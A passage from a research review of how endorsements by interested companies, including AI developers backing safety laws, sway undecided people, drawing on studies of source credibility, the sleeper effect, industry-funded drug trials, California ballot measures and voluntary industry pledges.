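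Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the ratio of giving to advertising. But the company with the better ratio also gave almost nine times as much, so students may have been responding to the size of the gift. An experiment that kept the gift at $18.3 million and varied only the advertising budget would separate these two explanations.

An AI developer that supports AI safety is much like a cigarette maker that supports cancer research. The cause is very close to its business, and the public often learns of its support from its own announcements. The developer cannot switch to a more distant cause without giving up the endorsement. It can let others report what it does and spend more on safety than on publicity, although some spending is hard to classify. Students who read about Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action might see it as a gift to a cause, or as advertising, since an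 advocacy group's work is to persuade people.

Later research partly supports these results. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *A Study on the Interaction between Corporate Reputation and Negativity Framing*, also found that companies with poorer reputations could improve how people saw their good works by choosing causes less related to their business. But when 1,717 people judged 71 companies in an experiment, news of good works raised the credibility of badly regarded companies but not of well-regarded ones. A badly regarded company has more room to improve, and most real good works are less provocative than a cigarette maker advertising its support for cancer charities.

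### Admitting self-interest

A company may do better to admit that it stands to gain when people already assume so. The marketing researchers Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier tested this in *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003) by varying how obvious a company's benefit was and what motive the company gave. They argued that people punish a company for benefiting only when it claims another motive. The company got its lowest ratings when its benefit was obvious and it claimed to be acting purely for the public. Acknowledging the benefit reduced the penalty.

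*The Perception of Deception*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that Forehand and Grier surveyed 160 students at a university on the US West Coast and that not all of them were sensitive to the mismatch. Grier told the magazine that "the perception of deception" made people sceptical, not the good works themselves. Coppock (2003), writing for managers in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, concluded that a company that benefits from its good works may do best to say so.

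By this reasoning, Chris Lehane was wise to write that people would adopt AI more readily if they trusted it. Any reader could work out that OpenAI would benefit from that trust, so an essay that mentioned only public safety might have made readers feel deceived.

However, admitting an interest works differently from arguing against one. The criminal who wanted stronger prosecutors was persuasive because readers could see no way he would benefit. A developer that explains how a law will help its business gives readers a reason for its support other than the law's merits. Readers may then think the developer more honest without thinking better of the law. Forehand and Grier measured opinions of the company, so their experiment can't show whether candour also increases support for what the company endorses.

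### How much the source matters to undecided people

A meta-analysis by Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, bears directly on undecided audiences. It pooled 54 sets of data from experiments in which some people read or heard a persuasive message from a credible source and others got the same message from a source with little credibility. Each experiment measured opinions soon afterwards and again an average of about two weeks later. Excluding one extreme result left data on 4,502 people.

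They sorted the experiments by whether the audience probably already had an attitude toward the topic. People usually have one about abortion or gun control, but are unlikely to have one about an invented product or peace talks between two unfamiliar countries. The figures below show how much more persuasive the credible source was, in standard deviations.

| Audience | Soon after the message | At the later measurement |
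|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, little or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, little or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The source mattered about three times as much to people with no attitude and limited knowledge (an effect of 0.75) as to people with both an attitude and plenty of knowledge (0.24). In the first group, the average person who got the message from the credible source was more persuaded than about 77% of those who got it from the other source. In the second group, the figure was about 60%.

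Kumkale and colleagues' explanation is that people with an opinion can consult it and people who know the subject can assess the arguments, but people with neither have to rely on who is speaking. Repeating the message seems to help such people form a view from its content. Among people without a prior attitude, the credible source's advantage was 0.78 when they received the message once and 0.53 when they received it repeatedly, a difference just short of statistical significance.

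People can also know a subject well without having an attitude toward a particular proposal. Kumkale and colleagues give the example of someone who knows a lot about mobile phones but has no opinion of a new brand. Someone who uses a chatbot every day but has never heard of SB 53 is in a similar position, so the second row of the table may describe them better than the first.

Applying these figures to AI companies has two weaknesses. First, Kumkale and colleagues inferred people's attitudes from the topic, and experiments on unfamiliar topics may differ from the others in other ways too. Second, credibility combines expertise with trustworthiness. A developer knows a great deal about AI but has a stake in the rules, so an undecided listener may find it credible because of its expertise and suspect because of its stake. The figures suggest that such a listener will care who is speaking, but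 they don't show whether the expertise or the stake will matter more.

### The sleeper effect

The table also shows that the source mattered less as time passed. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) found this in an early experiment on four topics. According to figures that Kumkale and colleagues calculated for the experiment, the trustworthy source's advantage fell over four weeks from 0.83 to 0.17 standard deviations on atomic submarines, and from 0.45 to 0.10 on a steel shortage. On the future of cinemas, the source made almost no difference even at first. Hovland and Weiss concluded that people had gradually separated what they read from where they had read it.

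People may become more persuaded by a message over time if they forget why they doubted it but remember its arguments. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. It would help a distrusted company, since people who first discounted its arguments because of their source would later find them more convincing.

Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, called the effect notoriously difficult to replicate and ran 16 experiments to find out when it occurs. Their main finding was that it appeared mostly when people got the message before learning why they should doubt it.

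*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled 72 data sets, most of them from American university students. Between the first and second measurements, people who had a reason to doubt the message moved towards it by 0.08 standard deviations. People who had received no message moved by the same amount, so fading doubt cannot explain the shift. Over the same period, people who had received the message from a credible source moved away from it by about 0.21 standard deviations. On average, the gap between trusted and distrusted sources narrowed mainly because the trusted ones lost influence.

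A true sleeper effect is more likely under particular conditions:

- The arguments are strong enough to persuade people by themselves.
- The reason for doubt is strong enough to suppress the arguments at first.
- The audience is able and motivated to think about the message.
- The reason for doubt comes after the message.

An experiment published in 1978 by Charles Gruder and colleagues met these conditions. People read a message about the four-day working week, then read in a note that its conclusion was false. At first they agreed with the message no more than people who had never seen it, but their agreement later rose by 0.44 standard deviations.

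Kumkale and Albarracín also checked whether distrusted messages backfired at first, and found that they did not. People who received a message along with a reason to doubt it still agreed with it somewhat more than people who received no message. Discounting therefore usually weakens an argument's effect without reversing it, and the criminal who argued for weaker prosecutors looks like an exception.

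For AI policy, the conditions that produce a sleeper effect matter more than its average size. The order of information favours a sleeper effect when a newspaper article sets out the case for a safety bill and reveals in its last paragraph that a developer paid for the campaign, but not when an opinion piece has a developer's name at the top. A bare statement that OpenAI supports a bill can hardly benefit from the effect, because it contains no argument that could persuade readers after they forget about OpenAI.

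Reminding people of the source can also undo the forgetting. In a 1953 experiment that Kumkale and colleagues include, Herbert Kelman and Carl Hovland reminded some participants of the source three weeks later. The credible source's advantage was 0.35 standard deviations at the start. After the three weeks, it was 0.75 among those reminded and 0.02 among those who were not. During a fight over a bill, opponents have good reason to keep reminding voters which companies support it.

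More recent research suggests that other judgements about a message fade too. Albarracín (2017) describes the reverse case, in which a credible speaker gives weak arguments. The weak arguments cancel out the speaker's appeal at first, but people may later forget them and remember that someone impressive supported the idea. A famous AI scientist who argues poorly for a bill might therefore be more persuasive a month later than on the day. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warning labels on fake news, reports that warnings help only briefly before people's political bias returns. The effect of labelling a message as industry-funded may fade in the same way.

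### Doctors and industry-funded research

Doctors can judge the methods of medical research for themselves, so they have less need than students to rely on the source. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 took part. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and which funder the summary named: a drug company, the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or none.

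The doctors recognised good methods, but they discounted company-funded trials. When a company was named as the funder, the odds that a doctor would be more willing to prescribe the drug were about a third lower than when no funder was named, and about half what they were when the NIH was named. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the discount was similar for high-quality and low-quality studies.

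Opinions differed on whether this was good judgement. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard, reported that the researchers were concerned by it and thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study, ran an editorial titled *Believe the Data*. But a summary for clinicians from the same publisher noted that past events had given doctors reasons for scepticism, and a post on the journal's blog, *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), sided with the doctors.

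The sceptics have a good argument, because a rigorous trial can still mislead when someone chooses which trials to publish. If a company runs ten rigorous trials of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a falsely favourable result, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look favourable. A doctor who sees only that trial will find nothing wrong with its methods. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, notes that internal documents released through lawsuits showed companies reporting favourable results selectively.

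This argument supports discounting a result only where the funder could have hidden others. If a company registers every trial in advance and publishes them all, a doctor who applies the usual discount gives good evidence too little weight, and patients may miss a useful drug. The size of the discount should depend on how much the funder could have left out, which doctors could not tell from a short summary. Likewise, when a developer publishes test results to support its case for a law, readers need to know whether the tests were sound and whether the developer committed in advance to publishing the results.

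Later experiments suggest that doctors may discount industry funding less consistently than Kesselheim and colleagues found. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019), 395 Dutch psychiatrists completed a survey assessing a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. Those who read that a company had funded the trial gave it 4.64 out of 10 for credibility, against 4.76 among those who read nothing about funding, a difference small enough to be chance. The trial with general practitioners also found no evidence that disclosing funding or conflicts of interest greatly affected doctors' confidence.

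People's stated scepticism is evidently a poor guide to how sceptically they read. When asked afterwards whether a drug company can influence a study's results, the psychiatrists gave an average agreement of 8 out of 10, yet they did not apply that belief to the summary they had read. Most physicians also say that they would discount findings from conflicted sources, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*.

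The experiments may have produced conflicting results because the participants knew different things about them. The American doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosures, while the Dutch psychiatrists knew only that the study was about how psychiatrists evaluate research. A doctor who knows that funding is the subject will pay attention to it and may want to appear sceptical. If this is the explanation, people may discount an interested party's claims much less in ordinary reading than when a researcher or journalist points out the interest. The studies also differed in country, specialty and the quality of the trials they described, so this explanation is a guess.

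Tijdink and colleagues' experiment also tests speaking against interest, although they did not present it that way. Half of the psychiatrists read that the new drug worked no better than an existing one and had important side effects. When a company funds a trial with that result, the finding goes against the funder's interest, much as the criminal's argument for stronger prosecutors went against his in Walster's study. Psychiatrists found unfavourable results more credible than favourable ones, by 0.81 points out of 10. But there was no sign that they gave unfavourable results extra credit when a company had funded the trial. They seem to have distrusted favourable results in general, regardless of who would gain from them.

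### From the laboratory to AI policy

The experiments on good works and on admitting self-interest measured what people thought of a company. The researchers did not ask the students who read about the cigarette maker whether they had become less supportive of cancer research. Yoon and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that publicity can hurt an endorser, but much weaker evidence that it can hurt a safety measure.

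Most participants were students. In Kumkale and Albarracín's collection, 88% of the data sets came from university students and 5% from randomly selected adults. Students read a lot for their studies, and they may be better than the average voter at following an argument and noticing who made it. They may also have weaker political loyalties. The discount could therefore be larger or smaller in the general public, and the experiments don't show which.

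Participants had to read the message, so the experiments probably overstate both how much an endorsement persuades and how much its source puts people off. They also leave out replies to the endorsement. In the experiments on companies, no rival group disputed the company's motives and no newspaper investigated its record, whereas an undecided voter may hear from supporters and opponents of a bill for months.

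A well-established laboratory effect may not appear in a new setting. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021) re-examined meta-analyses of experiments comparing two versions of a message, and calculated both the average of past results and the range in which the next study's result would probably fall. That range can be wide even when researchers know the average precisely. The review concluded that such choices make little difference and can't be relied on to help. It covered how messages are written, not who sends them, but the same caution applies to sources. A developer's endorsement of an AI bill is a new combination of speaker, subject and audience, so its effect could be well above or below the average for convicts, cigarette makers and drug companies.

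## Studies of real endorsements: ballot measures, elections and industry campaigns

In a real campaign, opponents respond to endorsements and many people never notice them. The laboratory experiments left out both factors, but several studies, none of them about AI, have examined endorsements during actual elections and advertising campaigns.

### California's five insurance initiatives

In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing proposals to reform insurance. Rates were high and rising fast, the legislature was deadlocked, and the campaigns together spent more than $80 million, according to Lupia. The insurance industry sponsored Proposition 104, under which drivers would claim from their own insurer regardless of who caused the accident, and Proposition 106, which would have limited lawyers' fees. Trial lawyers sponsored Proposition 100. Harry Miller, a dissident insurance executive,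 backed Proposition 101 with a state assemblyman. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader supported Proposition 103, which ordered a 20% cut in rates.

Voters found this hard to follow. About two weeks before election day, roughly four in ten likely voters hadn't heard enough about Propositions 100, 103 and 106 to have an impression of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Times Poll: Nader's Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*. When asked whether they trusted insurers or lawyers more, respondents most often said "neither". Nader, by contrast, had a 70% favourable rating. Proposition 103 passed with 51% of the vote, according to the paper's *Public's Enthusiasm Over Prop. 103 Passage Has Risen, Poll Finds*. The other four failed, after the insurers had spent more than $60 million.

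According to Consumer Watchdog, a group on Nader's side, Proposition 104 also contained a trap. When California voters approve two conflicting measures, the one with more votes prevails. The insurers had written clauses into 104 that contradicted each of 103's reforms, so someone who voted for both might have helped cancel 103, the stricter one. A developer that backs a mild national law to override stricter state laws is using a similar tactic.

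Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, asked whether badly informed voters could work out how to vote on the insurance propositions. The study used an exit poll of 339 voters in Los Angeles County. They answered questions about which propositions would do certain things, such as give discounts to good drivers, and said what position they thought the insurance industry took on each. Lupia then compared the votes of people with different kinds of knowledge.

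The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the other groups' votes and those of people who did well on the quiz and also knew the insurers' position.

| Initiative | Sponsor | Poor quiz score, knew insurers' position | Good quiz score, did not know it | Poor quiz score, did not know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | 0.5 | 20.0 | 27.8 |
| 101 | Dissident insurer | 2.4 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
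| 103 | Nader | 0.6 | 12.9 | 49.4 |
| 104 | Insurance industry | 0.0 | 8.7 | 17.8 |
| 106 | Insurance industry | 2.0 | 26.4 | 34.8 |

Poorly informed voters who knew the insurers' position voted almost exactly like well-informed voters who knew it. On Nader's measure, poorly informed voters who didn't know it were 49 points away from that well-informed group. Lupia's article left out voters who did well on the quiz without knowing the insurers' position, but the data include them. On every initiative, they were further from the well-informed group than voters who knew the position but did badly on the quiz. On these figures, knowing the insurers' position did more to bring voters close to the well-informed group's vote than knowing what was in the initiatives.

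### A distrusted endorser as a guide

The insurers' position was useful to voters because so few people trusted insurers. A voter who wanted cheaper insurance and assumed that insurers wanted the opposite could vote the opposite way from the industry on each measure.

In Lupia and McCubbins's model, a voter should ignore a speaker whose interests conflict with their own. If the voter instead did the opposite of what the speaker advised, the speaker could fool them by reversing the advice. The insurers couldn't do this because they wanted Proposition 104 to pass and would have had to campaign against it. Voters could also see the insurers' position from their spending, which is much harder to fake than a slogan.

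An endorsement that reduces support for a measure can still leave undecided people better off if they are right that the endorser's gain would be their loss, but if they are wrong, their distrust of the endorser will lead them to reject a good law.

Lupia's poll can't prove that knowing the insurers' position changed anyone's vote. People who knew it had probably followed the campaign more closely and may have learned other useful things. Some may have decided they disliked a measure and then guessed that insurers were behind it. The quiz also gave credit for leaving wrong options blank, and someone who guessed at random would have counted as well informed about half the time. If only ticked options count and wrong ticks lose a point, badly informed voters who knew the insurers' position are still closer to the yardstick than those who didn't, but they no longer match it almost perfectly.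 The gap is 3 to 8 points for those who knew the position and 11 to 36 points for those who didn't.

More seriously, the study didn't establish what policy each voter wanted. *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, by Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, reports an exit poll of 1,002 San Diego voters in November 2008 that did. Proposition 7 would have required California's utilities to generate half of their power from renewable sources by 2025, and the electricity companies funded a campaign of almost $30 million against it. Before asking how people had voted, interviewers asked whether they favoured a substantial increase in renewable power even if it raised electricity rates. About 26% of voters had cast a vote that contradicted their answer. Those who knew the companies' position had done so about as often as those who knew nothing about the measure, and knowing what the measure contained didn't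 help either.

That result considerably weakens the idea that voters can rely on an opponent's position alone, but it has two limitations. Some of the groups compared were tiny (only 2.4% of voters could answer all three knowledge questions), so the poll could easily have missed a moderate effect. Also, favouring renewable energy did not have to mean favouring Proposition 7. Some of the utilities' usual critics, including environmental groups such as the Natural Resources Defense Council, opposed it too, so an environmentalist who took the utilities' opposition as a reason to vote yes would have been misled.

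Burnett and colleagues found that voters erred mostly towards voting no. Of the voters who favoured renewable energy, 36% voted no, while only 12.5% of those who didn't favour it voted yes. This fits an older theory that people vote no on complicated measures to be safe. In 1988, the Los Angeles Times' polling director also expected confused voters to vote no. If uncertainty itself produces "no" votes, a developer that promotes a ballot measure and leaves voters puzzled about its motives may lose their votes even if they aren't convinced that the measure is bad.

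California voters rejected two more ballot measures backed by insurance industry money, in 2010 and 2012. The 2010 campaign for Proposition 17, on insurance discounts, advertised the support of 100 organisations, but a single insurer, Mercury General, provided virtually all the funding, about $16 million, according to Consumer Watchdog's *California Voters Reject Mercury General-Funded Ballot Question*. Mercury's chairman then funded a similar measure in 2012, which lost by 54.6% to 45.4%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 33 fight over auto insurance pricing ends in defeat* reported. The president of Consumer Watchdog, which had fought the 2010 measure, took the 2012 result as proof that voters don't trust the insurance industry. That may be right, but measures without an unpopular sponsor also fail, and we can't know how either measure would have done with a different funder.

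### Endorsements that cost votes

*How interest groups influence public opinion* (Dür, 2018) recounts a 1987 finding by Page and colleagues that public opinion often moves away from the side interest groups are pushing. On its own, the finding is ambiguous, because people may recoil from the campaigning, or groups may campaign hardest when they are already losing.

A field experiment can separate those explanations because it randomly assigns who hears from the group. Arceneaux and Kolodny (2009), in *Educating the Least Informed*, ran one during two close Pennsylvania statehouse races in 2006. A well-known liberal group had endorsed the Democratic candidates and was canvassing its core supporters, as well as some Republicans it thought likely to switch sides.

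Many of those Republicans took the endorsement as a reason to vote against the Democrat. Groups losing ground can't explain this, so the contact itself must have put them off. The campaign backfired with the people it most needed to win over. It also seems to have helped Republicans who paid little attention to politics, by telling them which candidate a liberal group preferred so that they could vote as better-informed Republicans would have.

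Dür points out that Arceneaux and Kolodny couldn't tell whether the group's name or its message had this effect. Party loyalty also contributed, since a Republican already had grounds to distrust a liberal group's choice of candidate. An undecided person has no such existing reason to reject a bill because OpenAI supports it.

In a telephone experiment, Lupia and McCubbins asked 1,464 people whether spending money to build more prisons was a good idea. A fifth of them heard only the question. The rest first heard that one of two talk-show hosts, the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed the spending. The host's influence depended on whether people thought he usually agreed with them and knew what more prisons would do. Lupia treats shared ideology as important only because it affects those two judgements. People will usually accept that an AI developer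 knows about AI, but they are less likely to think it usually agrees with them, because most don't know OpenAI's or Anthropic's views on anything else.

### Arguments and the names attached to them

In 2015, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, opposed a "religious freedom" law in Indiana that critics said would permit discrimination against gay people. *Assessing the Impact of CEO Activism* (Toffel and Chatterji, 2019) used the case in a survey of nearly 3,400 Americans to test whether political statements by chief executives change opinion.

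The World Economic Forum's *What happened when Apple CEO Tim Cook stood up for gay rights?* (2016) reports that about half of the people who were simply asked about an Indiana law supported it. Support was roughly 40% among those who first read that Cook feared the law would allow discrimination, but it was about as low when the same concern came from a politician or from nobody in particular. The concern about discrimination appears to have changed minds, and Cook's name added little. Poliquin and Hou's *Policymaker Responses to CEO Activism* contrasts this fall in support with a second experiment, on federal climate policy, where a chief executive's statement made no such difference.

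Cook's statement made supporters of same-sex marriage more inclined to buy Apple's products, and it did not make opponents less inclined to. An endorsement can therefore gain a company customers even if it doesn't help the cause.

Toffel and Chatterji chose issues with no direct connection to a company's core business. Few people would have expected Apple to profit from the defeat of an Indiana law. The connection is obvious when Sam Altman asks for AI to be regulated, so the experiment is better evidence of how much a famous name increases an endorsement's influence than of how much a financial stake reduces it.

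Dür separated the effects of names and arguments more thoroughly in a survey experiment on a proposed trade agreement between the European Union and the United States. A control group in each country gave its opinion of the agreement. Twelve other groups first read an argument for or against it. The argument was either vague (the agreement would benefit the economy) or specific (it would create 150,000 jobs). Some people were told only that "supporters" or "opponents" were making the argument, while others were told that it came from business associations or from named groups such as Greenpeace.

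Specific arguments were effective, particularly with people who knew little about the agreement. Knowing which group was behind an argument made little difference, even to people who said they trusted that group.

A second experiment, on the 2015 Paris climate agreement, produced an exception. In Germany and Spain, people who read that organisations such as Friends of the Earth opposed the agreement supported it less than people who read that large companies or business associations opposed it (Dür, LSE, 2018). People expect some companies to dislike a climate treaty, but if environmentalists dislike it, something may be wrong with it. Walster's experiment with the criminal who wanted stronger prosecutors showed the same pattern, which suggests that a source has most influence when its position is surprising.

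Dür's main finding is hard to reconcile with Kumkale and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which the source mattered most to people without a prior attitude. The most likely reason for the difference is that laboratory researchers chose sources that were plainly credible or plainly not, while most interest groups are neither. A group's name can't add or remove credibility if it means nothing to the listener, and Jungherr, Wuttke and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Source Like Any Other?* that interest groups have a low public profile and that few people hold strong attitudes towards them.

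That can't be the whole explanation. Dür also cites an experiment by Nicholson (2011) in which an invented ballot proposal got the same support whether its sponsor was the tobacco industry or a public-health group, even though tobacco companies are well known. Perhaps people who can read what a proposal does feel less need to ask who wants it. If so, a developer's endorsement would raise or lower support most when it is all a person knows about a bill.

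Adding endorsers doesn't necessarily help. In *Are citizens responsive to interest groups?*, a consumer organisation sent different versions of its campaign material to a representative sample of more than 5,000 people. The campaign changed what they intended to do as consumers but not their attitudes, and material from the organisation alone worked better than material it sent with a partner. Adding a developer's logo to an AI safety group's leaflets therefore might not make them more effective.

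### Unknown groups and their donors

A company that expects people to discount its views can pay an unfamiliar group to promote them. Weber and colleagues argued in 2012 that some groups persuade "precisely because they lack reputations" (quoted in Dür).

In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky tested whether disclosing a group's donors changes the effect of its attack advertising. Participants in an online experiment watched a group's advertisement attacking a candidate, and some also saw information about the group's donors. Those who saw the donor information were more supportive of the attacked candidate, which suggests that they had discounted the advertisement. There was some evidence that the size of the effect depended on how the information was presented.

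In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Fowler also tested advertisements from the candidates themselves. Attacks from an unknown group were more effective than attacks from the rival candidate, but only about as effective once the group's donors were revealed.

Disclosure reduced the unknown group's influence to that of an ordinary interested party. The advertisements still had some effect, and the result is not evidence that they backfired.

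The experimenters also told people the donors' names, which somebody has to uncover first in a real campaign. In 1988 the insurers sent money through organisations that looked like consumer groups, and a voter fooled by one of them could have applied Lupia's shortcut correctly and still voted the wrong way. The California child-safety coalition that OpenAI funded raises the same problem.

It is unclear how well this applies to AI bills, because both experiments used attacks on candidates. People may look harder for a hidden motive behind an attack than behind a call for safer products.

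### Philip Morris tells teenagers not to smoke

The closest precedent for an industry campaigning for safety against its apparent interest is probably "Think. Don't Smoke", a television campaign that the cigarette maker Philip Morris launched in 1998. Two years later the American Legacy Foundation began a rival campaign called "truth", which attacked the tobacco industry for deceiving people. Cigarette makers also funded the foundation, as a legal settlement with the American states required, but they had no control over its campaign.

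*Getting to the Truth* (Farrelly and colleagues, 2002) compared the "truth" anti-smoking campaign with Philip Morris's, using telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds conducted before "truth" began and ten months into it. Teenagers who had seen the "truth" advertisements were more likely to hold anti-tobacco attitudes and beliefs. Those who had seen Philip Morris's advertisements generally were not, and they were more likely to be open to smoking. Farrelly and colleagues concluded that the company's campaign was counterproductive.

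The surveys establish that the other campaign was associated with healthier attitudes and that the Philip Morris advertisements were not. The surveys are much weaker evidence that the advertisements made anybody want to smoke. Nobody assigned teenagers at random to see them, and teenagers who are already curious about cigarettes may be more likely to notice and remember a cigarette company's advertisement. Statistical adjustment can account for differences the surveys measured, such as age, but not for others.

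In 2006, Melanie Wakefield and colleagues avoided relying on teenagers' memories of the advertisements. They used television ratings to estimate how often the advertisements had reached teenagers in each area, and compared the estimates with surveys of more than 100,000 school students. Exposure to the tobacco companies' advertisements for young people had little relation to smoking. But among older students, each additional viewing of the companies' advertisements urging parents to talk to their children was associated with about 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past month. This was not a randomised experiment either, but the exposure estimates were for whole areas, so they did not depend on an individual teenager's curiosity about cigarettes. Together, the studies are good evidence that the industry's campaigns did little good, and weaker evidence that some of them did harm.

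Even a perfect comparison of the two youth campaigns couldn't have shown that Philip Morris's name made its campaign less effective, because the advertisements were so different. Philip Morris's advertisements told teenagers what to do, while the other campaign's told them that tobacco executives had been lying to them. To isolate the sponsor's effect, a study would have to show the same advertisement under both sponsors' names.

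### Which way do an AI company's interests run?

Most people can tell roughly what an insurer wants, and they know that cigarette companies lose money when people don't smoke. Voters in 1988 could easily see why the tobacco industry spent $16 million campaigning against a higher cigarette tax, which they approved anyway. AI developers' interests are harder to judge. A strict testing law might cost Anthropic money, or it might cost its competitors more.

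Developers also disagree with one another in public, as OpenAI's president and Anthropic have over state laws such as SB 53. Lupia's shortcut depended on the insurance industry having a position that voters could know and vote against. Voters who tried the same with "the AI industry" would get contradictory cues.

Someone who knows why Anthropic and OpenAI differ over a bill can learn more from their disagreement than from a joint statement, but undecided people seldom know the reasons. In 1988, voters evidently gave Harry Miller, the insurance executive behind Proposition 101, little credit for being at odds with the rest of the industry. Two weeks before the election, half of likely voters hadn't heard enough about the measure to have an impression, and only 11% planned to vote for it, though it may have deserved no more support.

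Californians could also check the insurers' recommendations against those of Ralph Nader, whom most of them liked and who had no insurance to sell. *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (Lupia, 1991) showed that without credible guides, voters can behave rationally and still choose the outcome they like least. A person who hears one developer praise an AI bill and another attack it, and who can't tell what either stands to gain, is more like those voters than like a Californian who knew what the insurers wanted.

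## Survey experiments on voluntary pledges and support for regulation

Developers that disagree about a bill can still make the same voluntary safety pledge, as seven companies did at the White House in 2023. People who hear about such a pledge may see less need for a binding law, an effect researchers call crowding out. A pledge might also increase support for a law or make no difference. Several teams have run survey experiments to find out which happens. Most tested environmental pledges, and none tested AI pledges.

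### Why a pledge could move opinion either way

Voluntary pledges can crowd out support for regulation even when no one is fooled. Suppose a voter thinks a problem does harm worth 100 and that a law would end it at a cost of 60. The voter should support the law. Then every company in the industry promises to halve the harm, and the voter believes them. The law would now prevent only 50 of harm at the same cost, so the voter should oppose it.

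On the other hand, a company that changes its practices concedes that there was a problem, shows that the change is affordable, and has less reason to fight a law requiring what it already does. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, list four beliefs that a pledge could change: how credible the company is, how necessary regulation is, how feasible it is, and how serious the problem is. (ESG stands for "environmental, social and governance", a label for corporate responsibility.) Because changes in these beliefs can raise or lower support for regulation, they expected pledges to have little overall effect.

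### Six environmental laws

The most extensive evidence for crowding out comes from an earlier project, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). The researchers asked Americans about strict environmental laws, and then asked whether they would still want those laws if companies had acted voluntarily. They varied how many companies joined the pledge (its breadth) and how much the companies promised to do (its depth). The pledges always fell short of the proposed law.

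| Proposed law | Shallow pledge | Deep pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Ban sales of bluefin tuna | Stop fishing in 20% of the tuna's waters | Stop fishing in 40% |
| Make all new cars reach 60 miles per gallon by 2020 | At least 40 miles per gallon | At least 50 |
| Ban genetically modified foods | Label them from 2020 | Label them from 2014 |
| Ban neonics, a group of insecticides that may kill bees | Train farmers to use them safely | Also refuse to sell to farmers whose crops attract bees |
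| Ban plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink | 30% recycled content | 70% recycled content |
| Ban wind turbines where birds might be at risk | Cut bird deaths by 25% | Cut bird deaths by 60% |

Participants first read an argument for the law and an argument against it, and gave their opinion. Then they read that either all or half of the companies in the industry had made one of the pledges, and gave their opinion again. They answered a third time with the number of companies switched from all to half, or from half to all. Malhotra and colleagues converted the answers from a seven-point scale to a 0–100 scale, with higher numbers meaning more support for the law.

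The respondents were 2,374 members, donors or political-alert subscribers of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group; 1,708 members of the public; and 923 government officials, about three quarters of them local. The table shows average support for regulation without a pledge and how many points it fell with one.

| Group | Support with no pledge | Fall: all companies, deep pledge | Fall: all companies, shallow pledge | Fall: half of companies |
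|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 69 | 20 | 14 | 2 to 3 |
| Public | 50 | 10 to 11 | 10 to 11 | 2 to 3 |
| Officials | 39 | 11 | 9 | Close to 0 |

One step on the original scale equals about 17 points, so a deep pledge by the whole industry reduced the average Audubon affiliate's support for the law by a little more than one step, from fairly supportive to almost exactly neutral. It reduced the average member of the public's support by about two thirds of a step. A further sample of 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition reacted much as the Audubon affiliates did.

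Support for a ban fell most among committed environmentalists, even though people with settled views are usually the hardest to persuade. They read that the tuna would be safer, which gives someone who cares about tuna a reason to want a ban less while still caring just as much. Their support also started higher, so it could fall further, and even after a deep pledge they were still about as favourable to a ban as the public had been without one.

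The exceptions involved wind turbines. In some of those scenarios, the pledge increased support for a ban. One possible reason is that many people think of wind power as clean, so a promise to kill fewer birds mainly reminds them that turbines kill birds.

### Breadth counted for more than depth

The public reacted about as strongly to shallow pledges as to deep ones, even though some of the shallow ones promised very little. Malhotra and colleagues chose 40 miles per gallon because it was close to the existing federal standard, and training farmers went only slightly beyond what the government already required of neonics makers. Participants saw only one depth for each law, so none could compare 20% of the tuna's waters with 40%. The Audubon affiliates still responded more to the deep pledges, probably because they, unlike most of the public, knew enough about conservation to tell a large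 promise from a small one.

A second experiment, with 608 officials, varied the share of companies taking part in smaller steps for four of the laws. Average support for the laws fell by about 3 points when 50% of companies took part, 1 point at 55%, 5 points at 75%, 8 points at 95% and 13 points at 100%. Increasing participation from 95% to 100% therefore reduced support by about as much as increasing it from 50% to 95%.

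The harm prevented doesn't easily explain this. If 95% of fishing companies stop fishing in part of the sea, they should prevent roughly 95% of the harm that the whole industry could, but their pledge had only about 60% of the effect on officials that an industry-wide pledge had. Perhaps people think it unfair that a few companies avoid the restriction, or expect those companies to take the business that the others give up. A law would deal with both problems.

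The contrast between pledges by all companies and pledges by half of them is probably somewhat exaggerated, because most of the answers came from people who had already considered other scenarios. A pledge by half the industry looks weak to someone who has just imagined the whole industry joining. When Malhotra and colleagues counted only the first scenario that each Audubon affiliate saw, a pledge by half of the companies still lowered support for regulation by 8 points if it was deep and 6 if it was shallow, compared with 19 and 17 for a pledge by all of them.

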